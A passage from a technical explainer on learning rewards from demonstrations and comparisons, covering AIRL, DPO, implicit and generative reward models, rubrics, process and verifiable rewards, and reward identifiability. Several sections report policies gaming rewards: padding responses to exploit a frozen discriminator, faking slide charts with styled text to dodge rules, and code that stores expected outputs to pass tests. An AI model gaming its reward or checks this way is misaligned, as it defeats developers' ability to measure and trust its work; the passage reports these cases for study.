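Fu and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, $g$ equals the true reward and $h$ equals the value function, each plus a constant. The proof requires that each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, that the true reward depends only on the state, and that the states are sufficiently connected. The unknown constant in the reward is harmless only if the agent cannot affect how long an episode lasts, as the earlier corridor example with 1.5 extra points per step illustrates.

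### Does the reward transfer to a changed environment?

Fu and colleagues tested this by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. In the first task, an agent had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the opening in the wall then moved from one side to the other. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports these average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

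| Method | Maze with a moved opening | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, reward depends on the state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL, original policy reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. With that reward, the ant learned a new way to move, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs, but it scored only about 40 percent of what the true reward achieved. The other methods in the table did not get the ant to move forwards at all. GAIL had learned to run almost perfectly with the undamaged body, so its failure shows that good imitation in one setting is weak evidence of transfer to another.

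Restricting the reward to states can reduce performance. When nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL with an unrestricted reward did about as well as GAIL. With a state-only reward, its score on a running robot called Half-Cheetah fell from 1,840 to 892, possibly because the true reward for that task also depends on the robot's actions. An engineer therefore has to know something about the form of the true reward before choosing the form of the learned one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that some such knowledge is unavoidable, since even perfect information about optimal behaviour in one environment does not determine the reward.

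### Is fine-tuning a language model already reward learning?

For a language model, a demonstration is a prompt with a good response. Developers normally use it for *supervised fine-tuning*, which raises the probability the model gives to each token of the response. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this training is a form of inverse reinforcement learning as well as imitation, even though it uses no explicit reward.

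The argument uses the same entropy-rewarding version of reinforcement learning. In it, the best policy satisfies $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the logarithm of the sum of $e^{Q(s,a)}$ over all actions. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and adding a token leads to exactly one next state. Without discounting, $Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1})$, and so

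$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

A token's log-probability is therefore a reward plus potential shaping. If these log-probabilities are added up over a whole response, the values in the middle cancel and leave

$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V(s_0).$$

Fine-tuning maximises the left side. On the right, $V(s_0)$ is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated returns of all possible responses, which is $\log Z$ for that prompt. The right side is therefore the log-likelihood from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning fits the policy and a reward for each token at the same time.

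But the equation does not determine a unique reward, because any change in $V$ can be offset by a change in $r$. The simplest choice is the fine-tuned model's log-probability, but the model can learn little from it. With the entropy bonus, the optimal policy is the fine-tuned model itself. Without the bonus, training favours short responses, because each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so adding a token never raises the total.

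Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability from a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{final}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s).$$

A token whose probability rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in the second half of fine-tuning receives a reward of 0.69, and one whose probability fell by half receives −0.69. In one example, the question was how much someone earns for 45 hours of work at \$10 an hour, with overtime paid at 1.2 times the regular rate. The researchers changed a correct solution so that it multiplied the regular rate by 2.2 instead of 1.2 for the overtime hours. The first "2" in "2.2" received a low reward, which located the error.

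The team fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further with these token rewards on the same prompts. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting models beat the versions that were only fine-tuned in 55 to 67 percent of comparisons on three sets of prompts. Giving the same total reward only at the end of the response worked less well in every case, though by at most 6 percentage points for three of the four models. Without the subtraction, the win rate was 40 to 51 percent, so the further training did not improve the models and often made them worse.

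The improvement thus depends on the halfway checkpoint, which the equivalence proof does not require. Li and colleagues also prove that a small error in the policy implies a small error in the reward, but that proof requires a penalty on the reward, which the equivalence omits. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theory is, and they suggest that the direction in which fine-tuning was moving a model is a useful reward for moving it a little further. Direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward network, also uses a difference between two models' log-probabilities.

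### PARED: a reward made of eight features

A reward computed from the log-probabilities of two models is hard to inspect, so *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) returns to a short list of named features. Its method, PARED, describes each response with eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. A logistic discriminator uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products to separate demonstrations from the policy's responses. The policy is trained with a KL penalty on the reward $\log D$, where $D$ is the discriminator's output. As the policy changes, PARED refits the discriminator on a mixture of old and new responses.

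OpenAI's GPT-5.1 produced the 4,000 demonstrations by answering 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children. The researchers fitted a separate discriminator for each audience and used both to train a single policy, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare the trained models' answers with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience. They presented each pair in both orders and excluded pairs on which the verdict changed.

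| Training method | Win rate, starting from the original model | Win rate, starting from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% | – |
| Direct preference optimisation | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, fine-tuning alone did better than PARED alone, and PARED was most useful as a second stage after fine-tuning. The comparison with direct preference optimisation is close, since the 95 percent intervals of 83.0 to 88.2 and 78.9 to 84.7 overlap and do not account for variation between training runs. With 500 demonstrations, PARED reached about 65 percent from either starting point, compared with 58 percent for fine-tuning alone.

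The third row of the table shows whether the demonstrations add anything to the two scores. They did for the fine-tuned Qwen model, because simply maximising the scores made it worse. For the fine-tuned version of Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters, PARED raised the win rate from 50.1 to 61.8 percent, but maximising the two scores raised it to 75.9 percent. Whether learning the right balance of features from demonstrations helps therefore seems to depend on the model.

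When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once and then froze it, responses grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The cause was easy to diagnose because the features were named. The discriminator had given length a positive weight, so the policy could raise its reward by writing more. By the end of training, a policy response scored higher than a demonstration about 92 percent of the time, but the win rate was only 58.1 percent. Refitting the discriminator during training kept the average length near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features also worked, with win rates of about 84 percent whether or not the discriminator was frozen.

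These results leave PARED with a version of GAIL's problem. Refitting protects the reward from exploitation but also weakens the reward as the policy approaches the demonstrations. The frozen reward can be stored and reused, but the policy exploited it. Neither version can capture a quality that the features don't measure. For example, if good demonstrations cite their sources correctly but none of the eight numbers reflects this, the policy isn't rewarded for doing the same.

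### GRACE: a reward written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward readable in a different way, by having a language model write it as Python code. The model reads expert and random trajectories and writes several reward functions. A program then uses AIRL's loss to rate how well each function separates the two kinds of trajectory. The language model receives one of the better functions, with examples that the function scored wrongly, and rewrites it. The best versions go on to the next round. In some tasks, a policy also trains on the current reward, and its trajectories join the negative examples so that the next round can fix any weaknesses they expose.

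On BabyAI, a set of tasks in a simple grid world, Sapora and colleagues used 8 expert trajectories per task for GRACE and 2,000 for GAIL. A single policy trained on many tasks succeeded 92 percent of the time with GRACE's reward, 31 percent with GAIL and 95 percent with the true reward. The comparison is not quite even, because GRACE's code read a table of every object's type and colour, while GAIL's discriminator worked from pictures. The language model also already had general knowledge about keys and doors, which GAIL's discriminator had to learn from data.

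Separating good trajectories from bad ones did not guarantee a reward that a policy could learn from. In a task with two doors to open, an early version of the reward code was correct but gave too little guidance, and the agent got stuck. The researchers then had the language model rewrite the function so that the reward rose steadily along the expert's trajectories, which solved the problem. In another task, which required opening a door that matched another, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for agents trained on the true reward.

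Rewards written as code work less well when states are long lists of numbers. On a simulated humanoid robot, GRACE's rewards led to average returns of about 5,900 at best, while GAIL and AIRL both reached about 6,500 with 200 demonstrations. On a simulated ant, GRACE did better than either. GRACE needs fewer demonstrations but more computing, with an average of about 2,000 language model calls to recover a reward for one of these robots.

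### Demonstrations compared with comparisons

It is hard to compare the effort that demonstrations and comparisons require because few of these experiments used human demonstrators. Trained policies, search programs and language models produced most of the demonstrations. The only human demonstrators were the taxi drivers and the people in a set of phone recordings used for GRACE. Their cases show that demonstrations are easy to collect when people already do the task and a device can record it. The drivers produced 100,000 miles of data in the course of their work. When someone has to create each example specially, a comparison is usually quicker, and Christiano and colleagues' contractors made each one in a few seconds.

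For some tasks, such as the backflip, nobody can provide a demonstration. According to The Gradient, people can easily recognise whether a simulated figure is running properly, but could hardly work out the movements of all its joints.

Demonstrations and comparisons also contain different information. A demonstration covers many decisions and shows a region of good behaviour that a policy might take a long time to find by chance. A single recording of a skilled Enduro player, for example, would contain many of the overtakes that an agent acting at random hardly ever makes. But demonstrations give little information about how the behaviours an expert never shows compare with each other. If a driver always takes route B, the demonstrations don't show whether route A is slightly worse than route C or far worse. A comparison can involve any two behaviours, including two bad ones, so it can correct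 the reward in situations that a learning policy reaches but the expert doesn't. In Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations to give the agent a start and comparisons to train the reward.

Whether the learner can outperform the demonstrator depends on how it uses the reward. Methods such as GAIL train the learner to match the expert's behaviour, so they aim only for equal performance. A learner that maximises the recovered reward can do better if the expert's lapses were random. In the example with three routes, the driver's trips have an average return of −2.31 under the learned weights, while always taking route B has an average return of −1.93. This is a real improvement if the driver's other trips were mistakes, but not if the driver sometimes wanted a change or had an errand that the features leave out.

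Consistent mistakes are worse, because maximum entropy treats them as preferences. If the driver never takes a shortcut because they don't know about it, the method infers that something about the shortcut must be unpleasant. With comparisons, the person only has to recognise the better of two journeys, and a policy can generate one that uses the shortcut. The learner can then do better than anything the person could demonstrate, as long as the person can tell which result is better.

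## Can a reward be learned without a separate network that outputs one number?

The methods described so far fit a reward first and then train a policy to maximise it. For language models, developers can merge the two stages, because the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. They can also keep a separate reward but replace the single score with a written judgement, a list of criteria, a score for each reasoning step or a program that checks the answer.

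### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one prompt $x$, the KL-penalised objective is a sum over all possible responses:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big].$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the policy that maximises this sum, which earlier work had already found. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into a minimisation, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

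$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominators summed to 1 over all responses. They don't, so the next step is to divide them by their sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The result is a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

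The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. This is the rule used earlier for the prompt with two responses, where the better one got a probability of 0.73 at $\beta = 1$.

### Direct preference optimisation

The formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

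$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In the example with two responses, the log-ratios are $\ln(0.73/0.5) = 0.38$ and $\ln(0.27/0.5) = -0.62$, and $\log Z$ is 0.62. Adding $\log Z$ to each log-ratio gives the original scores of 1 and 0.

For a real language model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible text. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore drop that term and put the policy they are training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$. What remains is a scaled log-ratio called the *implicit reward*:

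$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

It takes the place of the network's score in the ordinary comparison loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \operatorname{logistic}\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

This method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Fitting the implicit reward to the comparisons trains the policy at the same time, without reinforcement learning.

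At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is 0 and each response in a pair has a 50 percent predicted probability of being preferred. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising that probability to 73 percent requires the odds between the two responses to change by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Making each token in a 200-token response 5 percent more probable is enough to produce this change. As with an explicit reward model, pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on the update. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

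Writing the reward as a log-ratio does not restrict what it can express, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be written in this form by adding a term that depends only on the prompt. This term changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that a DPO policy is always the exact optimum of its own implicit reward, so the policy has already been optimised for any errors in that reward.

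### What DPO gains and loses

DPO's main advantage is simplicity. It doesn't generate text during training and needs neither a reward network nor a value function. It also did well in early tests by Rafailov and colleagues, who compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. On a task of writing positive film reviews, DPO earned more reward at every KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward. On summaries of online posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58 percent of the time.

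These models had at most 6 billion parameters. The evidence on dialogue is weaker because, in the paper's tests, a publicly available PPO model did not beat the model it was trained from. The paper instead compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled responses, and DPO did about as well or better.

DPO is simpler, but it learns only from the responses in its dataset, while a separate reward model can score new responses as the policy writes them. Scoring a response with the implicit reward also takes two full language models, the policy and the reference. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, the preferred response can become less probable during training, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Overoptimisation can also occur, even without an explicit reward model to exploit.

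### Do implicit rewards generalise to new responses?

An implicit reward can rank responses that were not in its training data, so researchers can compare it with an explicit reward model fitted to the same data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that the two fitted the training data about equally well. On five kinds of data unlike the training data, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3 percent on average and 7 percent at most.

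Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained both kinds of reward from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average percentage of pairs each kind ranked correctly; random guessing would give 50.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
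| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New responses from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward did worst when the wording changed but the meaning stayed similar. In a smaller experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both rewards ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit reward ranked them correctly only about 2 percent of the time, far worse than guessing.

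Razin and colleagues explain this by working out how one training pair changes the reward of an unseen response. If only the final layer learns, the change in an explicit reward is proportional to

$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_w - h_l),$$

where $h_{\text{new}}$, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states of the new, preferred and rejected responses. Hidden states largely reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response gains reward too. The change in an implicit reward also depends on whether the responses contain the same tokens. Next-token probabilities must sum to 1, so making "Yes" more likely at the start of a response makes "Sure" less likely there, although the two mean the same. The derivation keeps the hidden states fixed, but they were free to change in the experiments, and the predicted pattern still appeared.

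A rival explanation is that an implicit reward is harder to learn, because the same model must learn both to recognise good responses and to write them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the problem of finding a closed route through a graph that visits every point once, which is hard to solve but easy to check. The implicit reward ranked 99.3 percent of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit reward, although its language model never produced a valid route. This is possible because, with $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 1 needs correct answers to become at most 22,000 times as likely, and an answer that was extremely unlikely to begin with can become that much more likely and still almost never be produced.

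Implicit rewards did better in the third row of the table. After training on chat, they judged mathematics and code more accurately than explicit rewards did, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. All these figures measure ranking rather than the quality of the policy. Rafailov and colleagues took policies trained to summarise online posts and had them summarise news articles. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36 percent of the time, against 26 percent for PPO's.

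### Judgements written in words

A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes a critique of a response and then states a score or picks a winner. This result can serve directly as the reward, whereas the AI judges described earlier only labelled data for an ordinary reward model. Because the text is sampled, the model can give different results for the same response, while a scalar model returns the same number every time.

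DeepSeek's researchers built on this difference. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a model with 27 billion parameters, DeepSeek-GRM, that first writes the principles it will apply to a particular question. It then criticises each response and gives it a score from 1 to 10. In a preliminary test, principles that a model wrote for itself helped little in most cases, while principles that had already led to correct verdicts clearly helped. The team therefore made the writing of principles part of the training, which had two stages:

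1. **Fine-tuning on selected judgements.** The program sampled several judgements for each question. It threw out those that failed to give the best response the top score, and dropped questions that the model always judged correctly. For some samples it told the model which response was best, but the model then sometimes skipped the real analysis.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model earned 1 if its scores matched the known verdict and −1 otherwise.

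To use extra computing at test time, the program samples up to 32 judgements, shuffling the responses each time, and adds up the scores. Two answers that both get a 7 in one judgement may end up with totals of 221 and 208. Some judgements are poor, so a "meta" reward model, trained to predict which ones are right, selects the better half, and only those are counted.

A scalar model trained from the same starting model on compatible data averaged 68.6 on four sets of tests. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 with one judgement, 71.0 with 32 and 72.8 with the meta reward model. Most of the advantage came from repeated sampling, which takes a lot of computation, and from the meta reward model, which is also a scalar model. On questions with checkable answers, the scalar model still scored higher, at 66.7 to DeepSeek-GRM's 63.2. Lambert also reports that generative reward models tend to trail other reward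 models on benchmarks.

The second training stage rewards the verdict but not the critique, and a model choosing between two responses can be right half the time by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with critiques written by people. In many leading models, 20 to 30 percent of the correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. The figure was 26 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 percent for one specialised model with 7 billion parameters. Such cases were rare in mathematics, because faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right number.

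The exact percentages are uncertain, because another language model measured the similarity between critiques, and a valid critique can differ from the human one. This kind of measurement was right on 80 to 94 percent of 49 hand-labelled examples, depending on the method of calculating similarity. Even so, adding a bonus for critiques that matched the human ones also improved the verdicts. A readable explanation is therefore useful for finding faults in a reward model, but it may not be the basis for the score.

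### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one prompt or one kind of task. A language model judges each criterion separately, and a program combines the results. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which applies the method to essay marking, uses the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if response $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose a user describes chest pain. The rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 2 for plain language. A response that gives the advice in plain language but asks nothing earns 0.7.

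Developers choose the formula's weights, while a Bradley-Terry model learns such trade-offs from people's choices. Choosing the weights directly makes the reward easier to inspect and correct, but it brings back part of the original problem of writing a reward by hand, since the reward ignores any quality missing from the list.

*Rubricon* (2026) tests rubrics that a program writes and then refines. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 health prompts, using either these rubrics or those of the strongest competing generator. They scored the trained models' answers to 500 other prompts against expert-written rubrics. The results supported using the refined rubrics as a training reward. Scoring with expert rubrics is a fairer test than measuring how far the training reward rose, but both scores come from rubrics and could miss the same flaws.

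Rubrics can also be combined with other rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that used program checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either alone. But *PaperGym* (2026) points out that scoring each response with rubrics takes several calls to a language model, and that the policy can learn to exploit whatever the judge overlooks.

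### Scoring each step of the reasoning

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution rather than the whole response. An *outcome reward model* predicts whether the final answer is correct. According to Lambert, the usual outcome model makes this prediction at every token, but its training labels all come from the final answer.

Suppose a model computes $17 \times 24$ in three steps: $17 \times 20 = 340$, $17 \times 4 = 78$, and $340 + 78 = 418$. The right answer is 408, so an outcome model learns to give every token a low probability of success, including those in the correct first step. A process model learns to mark the first and third steps as correct and the second as wrong. The third step counts as correct because its addition is right, and the labels describe each step itself, not whether the solution can still reach the right answer.

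Lambert gives a common loss for steps labelled correct ($y_i = 1$) or incorrect ($y_i = 0$):

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big[ y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \Big].$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps and $p_i$ is the model's estimate that step $i$ is correct, given the problem and the earlier steps. Many datasets also have a neutral label. The network makes its prediction at the end of each step, for example at a line break, and training computes the loss only at those positions.

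Labelling is expensive because people must read each solution and mark every step, which takes experts in advanced mathematics. A cheaper method needs only the final answer. A program has a language model finish the solution many times from each step and counts how often it gets the right result. In the example, most continuations after the first step would reach 408, and few would after the second. The count measures the chance of success from a step, so it is closer to a value function than to a judgement of the step itself. This method would also mark the third step as bad, although the addition is correct.

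Another option is to ask a general language model to find the faulty steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a method called CAPO that gives every token the reward for the final answer, then subtracts a penalty from tokens in steps the language model marked as wrong. Keeping the final answer in the reward matters because a policy trained only on the sum of step scores could earn more by writing extra steps that are correct but useless, much like the corridor robot that collected points by pacing back and forth.

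### When a program can check the answer

A *verifiable reward* comes from a program that tests the response against a rule. The reward is typically 1 if the final number matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) credits DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, with showing how effective such rewards can be. Verifiable rewards need no comparisons and no learned parameters, and the same response always gets the same reward.

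Checking answers this way is, in one sense, a return to the hand-written reward. It works where the boat-race score failed because a correct answer to a mathematics problem is very close to what the developers want. A check can fully replace a learned reward when it accepts every good response, rejects every bad one and covers everything the developers care about.

Even in mathematics, a simple checking program may reject a correct answer because it is in an unexpected form. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes replacing a standard mathematics checker with a language model that checks answers in science and mathematics. Over 450 training steps, this raised results by an average of 2.0 percent. Code tests can wrongly accept a program that only stores the expected outputs.

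Rules for visual or open-ended work leave more gaps. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a system that generates teaching slides. Its reward is 60 percent a vision-language model's score and 40 percent geometric rules about problems such as overlapping elements and overflowing tables. The developers revised the rules through five versions as the policy found ways around them. At one point it began to fake charts with styled text, which the chart rules did not cover. Doing without a learned network therefore does not prevent exploitation.

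A check that tests only the final answer also gives full reward to a correct answer with an unreadable explanation. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that developers who can verify answers still have to decide whether to reward style, consistency or length. If every attempt at a problem fails, all of them earn 0, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. A process reward could still favour the attempts that came closer.

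A program can't judge advice, tone or the quality of a summary without using a learned model. It can check that a letter of condolence has fewer than 200 words, but only a person or a learned model can judge whether the letter is comforting.

### What developers reported using in 2026

Technical reports from 2026 describe mixtures in which the type of task determines the type of reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* gives the most detailed division:

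- programs check logic, code and the following of instructions;
- a language model checks answers in science and mathematics;
- a generative reward model compares other responses with a fixed reference response and estimates the chance that the new one is better;
- a language model with a rubric judges research reports, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

The third of these still learns from preference pairs, with a loss much like that of a scalar reward model.

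*GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. According to the paper, rules are precise but cover only what a deterministic program can express, and combining the three offsets the weaknesses of each. It also uses human-written responses, because training on model-written text alone tended to make the style wordy and formulaic.

Agent systems use similar combinations. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a program sends each attempt at a task to rules, to a rubric or to both, and a language model takes over if a rule fails to run. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict what an agent's surroundings will show next. Its reward mixes rubric scores and program checks in a ratio of 9 to 1. According to the paper, these objective checks make the rubric judge harder to exploit, although only part of the data has them.

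DPO is still used, but not always as the final stage. *Thomson* (2026) uses two rounds of DPO to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make good responses more common only if the model sometimes writes them, so the paper checks that DPO did not raise the average reward at the expense of the best responses the model could produce. On held-out tasks, the model earned more reward after DPO than before, both with a single attempt and with every larger number of attempts tested.

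These reports describe what developers chose in detail but give less evidence of how much each part contributed. They also come from organisations that publish their methods, so other developers may use a different mix.

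## How much of the intended reward can the data determine?

More or cleaner data does not always bring the learned reward closer to the true one. For example, rewards of 1 and 10 points for reaching a door fit even unlimited demonstrations equally well. Researchers call this *partial identifiability*. A better algorithm cannot resolve it from the same data, because the data do not contain the information needed to tell the rewards apart.

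### Rewards that produce the same data

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into data. For demonstrations, $f(R)$ is the behaviour of an expert who pursues $R$. For comparisons, it is the set of probabilities with which people prefer one behaviour to another. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the two rewards produce identical data. The most that any algorithm can learn from a source is therefore the set of reward functions that produce the same data as the true reward.

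Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. Let $g(R)$ be the thing engineers want to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2),$$

so that every reward in a group gives the same result. The rewards of 1 and 10 for reaching the door pass this test if engineers only want the best policy for the corridor. They fail it if engineers later subtract a charge for electricity, because a robot that earns 10 for arriving will accept a higher charge than one that earns 1.

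Further computation cannot reduce the ambiguity. If two rewards lead to the same action values, the policy and anything else computed from those values will also be the same.

### Potential shaping

The most important ambiguity is potential shaping, which changes a reward function as follows:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the *potential* $\Phi$ can assign any number to each state except those where the task ends, which must get zero. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change never affects which policies are best.

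Suppose a robot moves from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and then to a goal, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 for the last step. The potential $\Phi$ is 10 at $s_1$ and zero elsewhere.

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ to $s_1$ | 0 | $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$ | 9 |
| $s_1$ to goal | 1 | $0.9 \times 0 - 10 = -10$ | −9 |

The original return is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and the new return is $9 + 0.9 \times (-9) = 0.9$. Shaping adds 9 points when the robot enters $s_1$ and subtracts 10 one step later. Discounted to the start, those 10 points are worth 9, so the two changes cancel.

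Over a segment of $n$ steps, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, and the return changes by $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term is zero if the task has ended, and shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows if the task never ends. The return of a whole trajectory therefore changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the robot does, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Adding a constant $c$ to every step is a special case of potential shaping, with $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. In a task that never ends, this leaves the best policy unchanged. In a task that can end, the potential must be zero at the end, so adding a constant is no longer potential shaping and can change the best policy. This is why the corridor robot with 1.5 extra points per step never went through the door.

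### What each kind of data leaves open

The reward is also ambiguous when an action has several possible outcomes. On the slippery floor, a forward step ends in a slip one time in ten. A reward of 1 for every attempt has the same average as a reward of 0 for a successful step and 10 for a slip, so both lead an expert to the same choices. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between possible next states without changing the average.

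The table gives their results for unlimited data. It leaves out steps that cannot happen in the training environment, because no source determines the reward for those steps.

| Data | Main assumption | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | The expert takes every optimal action at least sometimes | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal where the expert goes |
| Noisily optimal demonstrations | A known formula links an action's value to how often the expert takes it | Potential shaping and redistribution between outcomes |
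| Noisy comparisons of segments | Errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, and segments can have any length | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Errors follow the Bradley-Terry model | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Noiseless comparisons of segments | People always pick the higher return | At least the overall scale, and much more in some environments |
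| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | People always pick the higher return | At least the overall scale and the same shaping as with noisy comparisons |

If we assume that the expert takes every optimal action at least sometimes, any action the expert never takes must be worse. This rules out the zero reward, which otherwise fits any behaviour, but the demonstrations don't show how much worse those actions are. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, except in the very smallest tasks, the learned reward can therefore have the right best policies and still rank other policies wrongly. This matters because training rarely finds the exact best policy, so engineers may have to choose between two imperfect ones. Noisily optimal demonstrations do determine the whole ranking, because the expert makes serious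 mistakes less often than minor ones.

Segment comparisons determine the most, but only if people can compare a single step with no step at all. The empty segment has a return of zero. If people prefer the step with probability $P$, its reward is

$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{P}{1-P},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the higher return. In the loan example, this comparison would show whether the first step is worth 0 or 9, which comparisons of whole trips cannot do. Real experiments are more limited, because clips of equal length leave the zero point open, and Skalse and colleagues do not settle what limits on segment length do in general.

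When a language model's whole response counts as one action, the trajectory has a single step, and potential shaping just adds an unknown constant to all of the reward model's scores for a given prompt.

### Why mistakes can be informative

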